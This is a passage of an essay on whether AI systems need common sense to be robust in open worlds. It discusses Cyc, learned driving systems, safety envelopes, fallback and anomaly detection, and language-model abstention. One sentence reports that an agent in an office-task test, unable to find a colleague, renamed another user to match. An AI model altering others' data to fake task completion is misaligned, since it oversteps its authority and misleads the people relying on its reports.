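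Kautz thinks the book's algorithms are inadequate for explaining surprises. Any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and a system needs a consistent way to choose the most likely one. The book relies on typical cases and defaults instead of probabilities, and Kautz argues that such a system needs an explicit rule to break ties between every pair of explanations under every combination of conditions. Ten explanations and twenty yes-or-no conditions give 45 pairs and 1,048,576 combinations, which would require about 47 million rules. The part of the system that needs these rules was supposed to make such a long list unnecessary.

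Probabilities express the choice much more compactly. Suppose one light in 10,000 is stuck, and a working light stays red for five minutes one time in a million. After five minutes, "stuck" is about a hundred times likelier than "working normally". The sound of a band then raises the probability of a parade without anyone needing to write a rule about bands and traffic lights. But the system still needs the facts that parades exist, close streets and often have bands. Kautz objects to how the book's system reasons, and that objection doesn't reduce the need for everyday knowledge.

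### Everyday facts have a long tail too

Even if common sense is the way to handle the long tail of situations, it has a long tail too, because most everyday facts are rarely needed. This is why Davis and Marcus expect the benefit to come so late.

A calculation shows one way that could happen. Suppose a system needs everyday facts with the same frequencies as the situations in the coverage table, so that the thousand most useful facts supply 97.6 percent of what it needs. But most problems require more than one fact. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York". To work out who was flying, a reader draws on knowledge about people, statues, passenger aircraft, the size of air cargo, the size of this statue and how far away people can see things. If a problem requires ten facts, and the chances of having each are independent, the chance of having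 all ten is the coverage raised to the tenth power.

| Facts known | Has one needed fact | Has all of ten | Has all of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 45% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 78% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 93% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 89% |

When each problem requires fifty facts, the first hundred facts a system is given are almost useless, even though they include most of what any one problem requires. A team that tested its system on such problems early would conclude that everyday knowledge did not help.

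Lenat's Cyc project tried to encode commonsense knowledge by hand. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a system needed about a million concepts to cover the full breadth of what people know, and that entering them would take roughly two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. They expected that enough knowledge would then let the system learn much of the rest by reading. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and about a million hand-written statements about them. Davis and Marcus report that a later research version had 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. They found it very difficult for an outsider to tell what the project had accomplished, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation.

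Cyc is therefore weak evidence either way. Supporters can say that the benefits were still to come at half a million concepts. But a theory that predicts little visible benefit until the work is nearly complete is hard to refute with incomplete work, and funders have reason to be wary of it.

The usual reply is that a system should infer most facts when it needs them, as in the cockroach example, instead of storing them. Inference can produce many conclusions from a small store. Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. In his letter to them, McCarthy described what he called "The Horse at the Birthday Party Problem". A system has information about horses and about children's parties, but none that connects them. Someone suggests bringing a horse to give rides. The system should then raise the questions of whether the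 horse is suitable for the children's ages, whether the birthday boy has a special role, and what to do about children who are afraid. It doesn't need stored facts about horses at parties, but it must combine its information about horses with its information about parties.

Inference is also difficult. Davis and Marcus ask how general the stored facts should be. If you stick a pin into a carrot, the hole is in the carrot, which presumably follows from a more general rule about sharp objects. They ask whether the same rule should cover a spade in the ground, a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, or a pin put into water, where the hole fills at once. A system with narrow rules would again need a long list of them, but a rule broad enough to cover all these cases would give wrong answers about water. Davis and Marcus knew of no general solution. A system with a trillion possible inferences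 also has to find the few that matter in time to use them. By 2019 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, but Brachman and Levesque still thought it lacked an account of when to use its knowledge.

### Marcus and Mitchell on learned systems

Systems that learn from examples have replaced hand-written rules in most applications, so critics now point to gaps in the training data rather than missing rules. Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, discusses a driverless-car crash involving an overturned double trailer. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the system had not been trained on pictures of one and could not identify it. A person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus wants machines to have the general rule "don't run into big things", which would apply to a trailer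 in any position, and argues that neural networks have no good way to learn such abstract rules.

Marcus's model for such rules is grammar. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who worked with him in the 1990s, made up the sentence "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". English speakers understand the verb at once, though they have never heard it and it resembles few verbs they know, because adding *-ed* works for any new verb. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, Marcus adds that more complicated domains tend to have more unanticipated outliers.

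In a column in Science, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a driver whose Tesla kept stopping abruptly at one spot for no apparent reason. Beside the road was a billboard showing a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car had identified the sign correctly, but it also needed the knowledge that a stop sign in an advertisement doesn't apply to traffic.

These critics have had to explain large language models, which know a great deal. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Davis and Marcus acknowledged that newer models no longer made the mistakes the two had found in GPT-3 in 2020. But the newer models made other mistakes. One implied that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. Davis and Marcus wrote that developers can fix any one example, but more keep appearing because nobody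 has found a robust solution.

Davis and Marcus also predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well without major progress in common sense. They cited a test in which the best model completed 24 percent of 175 office tasks. One agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to message, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. For that kind of work, either the forecast was too pessimistic or the models have acquired much of the common sense that Davis and Marcus thought they lacked, and the forecast includes no way to tell which.

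Marcus has kept to his position. The title of his February 2025 Fortune commentary calls the failure of "pure scaling" to produce AGI (artificial general intelligence) the most underreported story in AI.

Mitchell has conceded more. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recorded after an AI system had solved mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, she said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much. Five years earlier she had said that such machines could not transfer their brilliance to anything outside their training. Asked whether that was still true, she said she did not know how to discuss transfer when a model has been "trained on everything".

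Mitchell still considers current systems brittle. *Jagged Intelligence*, her 2026 essay in The Yale Review, reports that every model Apple researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on simple arithmetic problems when the researchers added irrelevant remarks, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. It also describes an older network that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often did. She takes such failures as signs that these systems' models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours. That claim is narrower than premise 4. It gives a reason to expect strange failures but leaves open whether a system with a model of the world unlike ours could be robust at a particular task.

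Other researchers in 2026 still treat common sense as missing from AI. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) places common-sense reasoning among the brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, and presents evidence that current benchmarks largely fail to measure such functions. If the paper is right, text and video of what people do may be a poor source of common sense, no matter how much is available. Stankovic (2026) calls the problem open after decades of research and asks whether a machine can have general common sense at all. If none could, the numbered argument would imply that no machine could be robust in an open world.

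### How well the premises stand up

**Unfamiliar situations will arise.** In an open world, this is almost certain for a system that knows only what it has encountered, but less certain for one with very broad training. Mitchell's remark about models trained on everything applies here, because we can't tell which situations are unfamiliar to a model without knowing what it has learned.

**Some of them matter.** Whether this premise holds depends on the standard and the job. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that knowledge beyond a competent practitioner's was useful but not often needed, and they counted thousands of expert systems that already existed. A brittle program can be worth having when someone checks its output. The premise is much harder to deny for a self-driving car, since a single failure can kill.

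The qualification problem is a convincing argument that no list can cover every situation if each situation needs its own entry. It is less convincing if one entry can cover endless situations, as adding *-ed* covers verbs that nobody has invented yet. Marcus's rule about big things is such an entry. An engineer could write it into a car with a sensor for large solid objects, and the car would avoid the overturned trailer without knowing what a trailer was. His example shows the value of a general rule, but the rule need not come from common sense. The rule has exceptions, since a car can drive through a big cloud of steam, so someone still has to judge how often the exceptions matter.

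**Only common sense works in general.** Nearly all the evidence for this premise consists of stories in which a machine fails and a person would have succeeded. These stories show that common sense would have been enough, but not that it was the only solution. Commonsense knowledge about billboards would have kept the Tesla from braking for the sheriff on the billboard, but so would a note about that billboard on its map. The argument also needs the claim that such substitutes aren't enough to make a system robust.

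The strength of that claim depends on how often unfamiliar situations arise and how many failures the standard allows. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the standard allows one failure in 100,000. Even if the system never fails in familiar situations, it must respond acceptably to 99 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Premise 4 then means that no combination of substitutes can reach 99 percent. If the standard allowed one failure in 2,000, premise 4 would mean that no combination can reach even 50 percent, which is much harder to believe. Neither McCarthy nor his successors give these figures, so their examples cannot show whether premise 4 is true.

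Absurd mistakes also do not prove that a system is missing a faculty. *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, interprets Marcus as arguing that mistakes no human would make prove that AI lacks a specific skill of modelling the world. The post argues that people have no such separate skill either, only messy patterns of thought that come close to one when they work well. The writer put some of Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who did only a little better. If this argument is right, a system could keep improving without a new component for common sense, but common sense could still be necessary.

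The best defence of premise 4 is that most substitutes for common sense depend at some point on a system stopping or asking for help when it cannot handle a case, so it has to detect such cases. MYCIN could detect the easy ones. If a user entered a bacterium that was not in its data, it returned "unrecognized response". It gave no such warning for cholera, because its data included the bacterium and a drug to treat it. But it had no information that the patient might die before the drug worked, and no check on the input would have revealed this gap.

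Stopping is usually the safe choice for a car, but it also has exceptions, such as on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. For the car at the stuck light, staying stopped is the problem, as it was for some of Waymo's robotaxis when a blackout put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. A designer can add a rule for railway crossings and another that calls a person after five minutes at a light. Those rules will have exceptions too, but premise 4 is true only if the remaining exceptions are still too frequent or too harmful for the standard the system has to meet.

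## The case that common sense is helpful but not required

Many engineers treat common sense as one of several ways to make a system robust. They reject premise 4 because they think a combination of other measures can produce acceptable behaviour in unfamiliar situations or keep those situations from arising.

Advocates of common sense have granted part of this case. Brachman and Levesque, who make an exception for chess, list Go, facial recognition and the diagnosis of infectious diseases among AI's greatest successes, and credit expertise for all of them. Davis and Marcus accept partial success in some applications, and reported that as of 2014 few commercial systems made significant use of automated commonsense reasoning. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) added that robustness also requires good engineering practice, such as redundancy and specified tolerances.

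The exception for chess applies only to closed worlds. Accepting partial success concedes even less, because a system can be useful without being robust. Supporters of substitutes for common sense still have to show that those substitutes can make a system robust in an open world.

### Robustness of the whole system

Their argument begins with a principle from safety engineering. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson of MIT: "safety is a system property, not a component property". On her account, accidents usually come from several incidents at once and from unintended interactions, and rarely from one failed part. The waiter robot is one component of a drinks service, so the service may be robust even if the robot can't tell a cockroach from an olive, as long as the caterer stores the glasses upside down and inspects each tray.

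Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, argued in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world. No one can list every condition an action needs to succeed (the qualification problem), and learning a model of everything would take an extremely large amount of data. Living things are robust even though any models they have are incomplete and perhaps inaccurate. They carry two copies of most genes, for example, and they spread out so that one fire or drought does not kill them all. The comparison is limited because populations evolve robustness through the deaths of individuals, an approach that would be unacceptable for a fleet of cars.

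People act on this view more often than they argue for it. Its clearest advocate is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks (2021) wrote in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that just about every successful deployment of AI has a person somewhere in the loop or a very low cost of failure. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he agrees with the other side that human drivers deal with tumbleweeds and sheets of styrofoam by using abilities that have nothing to do with driving, and that a system without such abilities needs training for each of a million rare events. But he concludes that engineers should "put boxes around our AI systems" and control where people use them. Companies such as Waymo and Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, restrict their systems in this way and describe the restrictions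 in their publications, mostly without discussing whether common sense is necessary.

### A smaller job or a simpler world

The most direct substitute for common sense is to narrow the operating domain. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Engineers define the task and the conditions in which the system may work, list the known hazards, set a safety margin around each, and design a controller that maintains those margins.

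Suppose one in 1,000 of a self-driving car's encounters is unfamiliar. Four fifths of the unfamiliar encounters happen in snow or on unmapped roads, which account for a fifth of the car's driving. If the company keeps the car away from both, only one encounter in 4,000 is unfamiliar. By giving up a fifth of its business, the company has cut the rate of unfamiliar encounters to a quarter of what it was without teaching the car anything new.

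This works only if the boundary keeps unfamiliar things out. Dietterich's group trained a classifier to identify small animals from streams, because the mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water. It learned 54 kinds and identified about 90 percent of specimens correctly. But stream samples can also contain leaves, trash and insects outside those 54 kinds, since the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects. By a simple estimate in 2011, the best balance between the two types of error would still have the classifier accept 20 percent of unfamiliar items and reject 20 percent of the kinds it knew. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem.

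Engineers can also change the surroundings to suit the machine. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this *enveloping*, after the robotics term for the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher works inside a box that its makers designed around it. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to Floridi's work notes that the result is indistinguishable from washing by hand, though the process is drastically different. Floridi (2013) describes how enveloping used to be limited to the inside of a machine or factory. A driverless metro line extends the idea across a city. Rails fix the train's path, fences and platform doors keep people off the track, and signals show whether the next section is clear.

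Changing a system's surroundings can deal with situations that nobody has listed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper on system safety from MIT, recommends measures such as replacing hazardous materials with harmless ones and using plugs that fit only the right socket. It grants that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that they can prevent whole classes of accident by analysing the hazards. For example, a bridge that carries a road over a railway prevents trains from hitting stalled cars, sheep, and drivers who ignored a broken signal, even if its designers did not anticipate all of these cases.

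Public streets are harder to change. A city could bury its power lines and fit traffic lights with radios that report faults, which would help the car at the stuck light. But it could not keep every child, dog and cyclist off its streets and still be a place where people want to live. New equipment can also fail in new ways, and a blackout that stops a traffic light may also stop its radio.

### Practising rare cases

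If engineers cannot prevent a system from encountering a rare situation, they can prepare the system for it in simulation. In the earlier coverage example, the 100,000th kind of situation turned up once in about 83 million encounters, but a simulator can present it ten thousand times in a day.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Replaying recorded traffic is little use for practising this, because the other cars do not react to the robotaxi. In Waymo's *closed-loop* simulation they do, so the system can learn what happens if it brakes or swerves. Waymo also uses an automated critic to look for bad driving, both in tens of billions of simulated miles and on the road.

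The simulator still has to produce the right situations. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) list stop signs that a car should disregard, including signs on shirts, on open gates, on the sides of buses and upside down in the hand of a traffic officer. They observe that models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data were still not robust to rare road scenes. Mobileye similarly argues that each tenfold increase in time between failures is harder to get from data than the one before.

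Training on some rare cases may not help with others, either. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) generated videos of familiar objects in odd places, such as traffic lights being carried as cargo. They used a *vision-language model*, which has general pretraining on images and text and can reason about a scene, to judge whether a car in each video had acted appropriately. After extra training on some of the videos, the model was right 93.6 percent of the time on new variants of the same scenarios. On scenarios absent from the extra training, it was right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a similar set-up without any extra training. The study used few scenarios, but the result suggests that testing a system on close variants of its training cases can make it look much more robust.

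### Limits that need no understanding

Some rules, like Marcus's rule about big things, protect a system in situations it does not understand at all. The caption to an article on the long tail in Mobileye's *Physical AI* (2026) reads, "Knowing the obstacle exists means we can navigate around it."

The best-known set of such rules is Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as a minimum that every self-driving car should satisfy and that others could verify. Its rule for following another vehicle requires a gap of at least

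vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

Here v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the time the car takes to respond. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, at c. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it responds, the third gives its stopping distance, and the last subtracts the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead.

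Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour), the car responds in half a second, and a, b and c are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The car must then stay at least 55 metres behind. For a stationary object, w is zero and the distance rises to 111 metres. The formula gives the same distance whether the object is a mattress, an elephant or an overturned trailer.

Waymo uses a comparable safeguard. A separate onboard system checks every path the main system proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and can reject it.

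These limits depend on assumptions about the world. The car's sensors have to detect the mattress from 111 metres away, and on ice, where the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need 255 metres. The rule also covers only collisions. Adejumo and colleagues describe a charged fire hose lying across a lane, which a car can mistake for flat debris. Any adult at the scene of a fire would know not to drive over the hose, but a rule against hitting large objects would not stop the car from doing so.

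### Stopping and asking for help

When other measures fail, a system can use a *fallback*, which means stopping, declining to answer or asking a person. Brooks gives the example of the handle on a Roomba, which lets the owner pick up the robot when it gets stuck.

Suppose a system errs in 0.1 percent of cases and flags 90 percent of those errors for a person who always gets them right. Errors remain in 0.01 percent of cases. More generally, the remaining error rate is

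e × [(1 − r) + r × h]

where e is the system's own error rate, r is the share of its errors that it flags, and h is the share of flagged errors that the person fails to correct. If the person fails on 5 percent, the remaining error rate rises to 0.0145 percent. Better helpers can lower it to 0.01 percent but no further, because nobody asks them about the rest.

The errors a system fails to flag are unlikely to be a random sample of its errors. Suppose 85 of every 100 errors occur in familiar but confusing cases, and the system flags 99 percent of these. The other 15 occur in unfamiliar situations, and it flags 40 percent of those. It still flags 90 percent overall, but about nine of the ten errors it misses are in unfamiliar situations. However good the people who review flagged cases are, they can't correct the errors a system makes in situations it fails to recognise as unfamiliar, so its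 error rate can't fall below the rate of those errors.

False alarms are the other problem. If the system also flags 1 percent of the cases it would have handled correctly, its helpers receive 90 real errors and 999 false alarms in 100,000 cases, or about eleven false alarms for each real error. Police in South Wales had a similar ratio when they used face recognition at 15 public events. It helped them catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but also produced 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, thinks a police force could cope with this by having people check every alarm. An officer confronting an armed suspect could not check alarms from a body camera this way.

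Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. Studies of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers suggest that such reliability requires crews to treat a lack of failures as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough, to practise improvising, and to let anyone halt operations. Dietterich wants AI systems to support this by modelling their own expertise and that of the people around them, so that they can send each problem to the right person. Relying on people in this way can be expensive. Brooks describes shops without checkouts where each customer took up an hour or more of remote workers' time, because the workers had to watch video to see what was in the basket.

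### Detecting the unfamiliar

A fallback needs something to trigger it. Many detectors use the confidence of a neural network classifier, which gives each possible label a score and converts the scores s₁, s₂, … to probabilities:

p(k) = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

If the highest probability is below a threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs scores a picture 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The softmax formula turns those scores into a 98 percent probability of "cat". A picture of an aeroplane could get the same scores if it happened to contain some feature that separates cats from dogs. It would then also get a 98 percent probability of "cat", because the probabilities must add up to one and neither label means "something else".

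Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. Another method gives the network a second task that it should do poorly on unfamiliar inputs. In Dean Pomerleau's self-driving van of the early 1990s, a network produced both a steering angle and a reconstruction of the camera image. A poor reconstruction indicated that the steering angle might be unreliable.

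Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most of these methods measure the wrong thing. A network can have low confidence when choosing between two familiar labels, or high confidence about a kind of object that wasn't in its training data. They tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image models at the usual threshold, which accepts 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of every 100,000 images were unfamiliar, a detector with these rates would catch fewer than 40 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

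The obvious fixes did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues took a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines and added a third label for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples. The network then classified bottles and cans correctly, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Flagging inputs on which several networks disagree becomes less useful as training data grows, because the networks come to agree even when they are wrong. Larger models trained on broader data did better, but the gains came slowly.

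Dietterich's explanation is that such a network detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. It may flag an elephant as unfamiliar because the head activates few of the features the network has learned, not because of the trunk. A network that had learned elephants would therefore fail to detect the wings on a winged elephant. The better detectors Dietterich reviewed ranked a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one 73 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

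For language models, the equivalent skill is declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even the leading models of the time did this poorly. Some declined almost every question in one unanswerable set but almost none in another. Larger models were no better, and training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining even as it improved their answers.

Part of the cause may be the way developers score models. If a wrong answer scores no lower than declining, a model should always guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right expects p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only when p is above 90 percent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared training with similar penalties to using a separate program that decides whether to show an answer. On one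 set of trivia questions, the separate program showed more answers than a simple confidence filter did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. The paper does not claim that this shows reliable judgement across different sets of questions.

Models can also appear to get better at declining for other reasons. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that models trained to decline looked better mostly because they had become better at answering. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. Many models were selective, but the small models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, the same false-alarm problem as before.

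Researchers have begun to use vision-language models to monitor driving. Adejumo and colleagues built a monitor that uses the start of a video to predict what a good driver would do next (continue, slow, stop or wait), then compares this with what the car did. It caught 77 percent of wrong actions, compared with 54 percent for a model that assessed the whole video in one step. It also flagged 12 percent of correct actions as wrong. That rate would be far too high on ordinary roads, but every test scene was unusual, so the rate in normal traffic may be lower.

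The monitor caught some kinds of mistakes much more reliably than others. In one variant reported by Adejumo and colleagues, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, which is usually more dangerous. That variant also took a median of 47 seconds per video. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, got a smaller model to respond in about half a second, fast enough for one or two checks a second alongside the main driving system. However, one method of compressing the model cut the share of anomalies it caught to 10.6 percent. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) calls prompting such models unreliable for safety-critical use.

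### Several weak measures together

None of these substitutes comes close to handling 99 percent of unfamiliar situations, as the standard in the earlier example required, but engineers can combine them. If four measures each handle 70 percent of the dangerous cases that reach them, 0.3⁴, or 0.81 percent, get past all four, which is within the 1 percent that the standard allows. The best argument for substitutes is that several mediocre measures can meet the standard together.

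The multiplication assumes that the measures fail independently of one another. If all four fail in the same 2 percent of unfamiliar situations, the system misses the standard however well they handle the rest. The charged fire hose could be such a case. It lies on an ordinary street inside the operating domain, it may be missing from the training data, it is too flat to trigger the collision rule, and nothing would prompt a car that classifies it as debris to request help. Whether substitutes are enough depends on how often they fail together in practice, which nobody can calculate without data.

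### When human judgement fails too

Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason not to rely on common sense. They argue that handling the long tail requires more than human-level robustness, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed that even groups of people have great difficulty with rare, extreme events. A machine with a perfect copy of human common sense would presumably have the same difficulty.

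Machines can also create extreme events too quickly for people to use their judgement. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and to one another, and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. The pause was a hard limit that required no understanding of what had gone wrong.

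This argument shows that common sense is not sufficient for robustness in extreme events, but a system might still need it along with other things. The argument also has little bearing on the cockroach, the stuck light or the fire hose, which nearly any adult would handle well.

### Borrowed common sense

Advocates of common sense can reply that a car that avoids snow has not learned to drive in it, so the car is robust only at a smaller job than driving anywhere. This is a sound objection to the claim that substitutes for common sense suffice for every task. It matters less to a customer who only wants to cross Phoenix, provided the company states the operating domain and the standard the car meets.

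They can also reply that the people around the machine still supply the common sense. Mobileye's *When It Comes to AV Safety Experience Counts* says that driving decisions must comply with the common sense of human judgement, and describes the company's rules as a mathematical version of common-sense notions such as "dangerous situation". Someone also had to think of excluding snow. Even bystanders can supply some of it. Dietterich imagines a car that must keep 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, so the car records a gap of more than 2 metres and no problem.

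If the question is what the machine itself needs, borrowing common sense from people is a legitimate answer. The drawbacks depend on who lends it. Designers use theirs once, and every car in the fleet benefits, but only in the situations their measures cover. Remote helpers can deal with situations the designers never imagined, but the company has to pay for their time on every call, and they may respond too late. Some fixes need no AI. A bridge over a railway and a rule about following distance, for example, both cover endless special cases. Brooks therefore seems to go too far in arguing that the fixes for special cases are themselves "AI-complete", roughly meaning that each would take a more capable AI system than the one it repairs.

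The most serious reply is that recognising an unfamiliar situation may itself take common sense. In one published example, the monitor that Adejumo and colleagues built dismissed a stop sign on a billboard because nobody would mount a real one there. The model had picked up that everyday knowledge in general pretraining. Cruder triggers include a timer that detects when a car has waited five minutes at a light and a Roomba's check for stuck wheels. But these only catch a system that has stopped making progress, so they would miss one that drives over a hose while its confidence is high.

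A system with common sense would also need a trigger for using it, and Brachman and Levesque list that mechanism among their open research questions. If the trigger has to draw on everyday knowledge, a system with a fallback still needs common sense, but in a monitor instead of in the driver. The monitor's job may still be easier, because it only has to recognise that something is wrong, while the driver also has to work out what to do.

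## The case that general training already supplies common sense

The monitor that dismissed a stop sign on a billboard got its everyday knowledge from general pretraining. People who hold the third view expect this to become normal. They can accept that a robust system needs common sense, but they think a system built for one task can inherit it from a general model, so nobody has to build it by hand.

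If general training already supplies common sense, engineers need not settle whether it is necessary, because a team that starts from a general model gets it either way. But pretraining might leave out too much, or what it supplies might be lost when engineers turn the model into a task-specific system.

### Language instead of logic

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who led a project on common sense at the Allen Institute for AI, connects this view to the older research. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022), Choi blamed the failure of earlier projects on their use of formal logic. A logical system needs someone to supply its concepts and rules in advance, and nobody knows how to do that on a large enough scale. Concepts combine without limit, and many have no name, so describing one often takes a whole sentence. Choi concluded that researchers should store everyday knowledge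 in ordinary language. People learn about the world from language even though it is ambiguous and books contradict one another.

Choi also thought that logic is designed for the wrong kind of conclusion. In her example, people who see a drawing of two monsters running through a tunnel assume that one is chasing the other, and that the chaser is hostile and the other monster afraid, although the two faces are identical. These are guesses at the best explanation, and people would drop them if they learned that the monsters were rehearsing a dance. A system that accepts only guaranteed conclusions would never make such guesses. People make them immediately, without listing the alternatives. Similarly, Choi pointed out, a language model writes its text word by word without considering every other possible sentence.

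Choi's group trained its model COMET on ATOMIC, a collection of 1.3 million everyday facts and rules written in plain English, which Choi compares to a textbook for language models. The group tested COMET on an example Marcus had used to criticise language models, in which a man called Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches. COMET predicted that Gary wanted to start a fire and had probably needed to get a lighter first, although ATOMIC contained nothing about stacking kindling.

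Choi did not fully hold the third view. She wrote that language models without such a textbook fell far short of robust common sense. On simple moral judgements about everyday situations, GPT-3 was right 52.3 percent of the time, while a model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements was right 80 to 92 percent of the time. But she also reported that her colleagues had used GPT-3 to write a new version of ATOMIC that was larger, more diverse and of higher quality than the human-written one. GPT-3 therefore seems to have already learned much of what the textbook contains, even though it often failed to apply it.

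Since 2022, teaching AI systems common sense separately has come to look less important. General models now score higher than a small group of people did on one test of everyday reasoning, and Waymo has built a general model into its driving system.

### How prediction picks up everyday facts

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. If it gives the actual next word a probability of p, the penalty is −ln p, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

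*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what a model can learn this way. Joe has sold his house, bought another, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". Any reader can tell that "it" is the old house. In May 2021 Google reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". A model that considered "old" and "new" equally likely at that point would have an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, while one that matched Google's counts would have an average penalty below 0.0001. Training therefore strongly favours the second model, and nobody has to write down that people move out of old houses and into new ones.

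Leora Morgenstern, who helped develop the test this example comes from, told Communications of the ACM that the statistics of text reflect "some part of the commonsense knowledge that exists". She thought they missed connections between words that are far apart in a text and connections that nobody writes down. A table of phrase counts would miss both. A large network can do better if it learns something more general, such as that people leave a place they have sold, because one such pattern improves its predictions in thousands of different sentences.

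### How a task system inherits the knowledge

The simplest way to pass this knowledge on is *fine-tuning*, in which engineers continue training a general model on examples of the task. But narrow training can weaken the model's general abilities. In the driving-monitor experiment described earlier, the model with extra training did worse on new kinds of scenario than a similar set-up without it.

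Another method is *distillation*. A large "teacher" model produces answers for a large collection of inputs, and engineers train a smaller, faster "student" model to reproduce them. The student is trained on the teacher's answers only for the inputs in that collection. Suppose the collection has a million street scenes, and a burning car appears in one scene in ten million. There is about a 90 percent chance that the collection contains no burning car, which would leave the student with no example of how the teacher would respond to one. Engineers can add simulated fires, but only if someone thinks to include them.

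*LUDIUS* (2026), a test of social skills for household robots, offers some evidence of what a student model learns from a teacher. After training partly on recordings of the teacher at work, the student carried out its decisions about as reliably as the leading models did, but its reasoning still lagged behind theirs.

Engineers can also keep the large model and consult it while the system is running. This preserves the most knowledge but takes time. Even the faster of the driving monitors needed half a second to answer, and a car at 67 miles an hour travels 15 metres in that time.

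### Waymo's design

Waymo combines all of these methods. In October 2024, Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* announced an architecture that joins the company's driving models to the "world knowledge" of general models. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, also from Waymo, describes how the architecture works.

Two components interpret the scene. One combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify the objects around the car fast enough for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini, Google's general model, and then fine-tuned on driving data. It works from camera images and is meant for rare or complicated scenes. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

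Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that considered only where objects are would drive past. The vision-language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. In another example, a police officer directs traffic by hand after a collision, and the car has to work out what the gestures mean in that scene.

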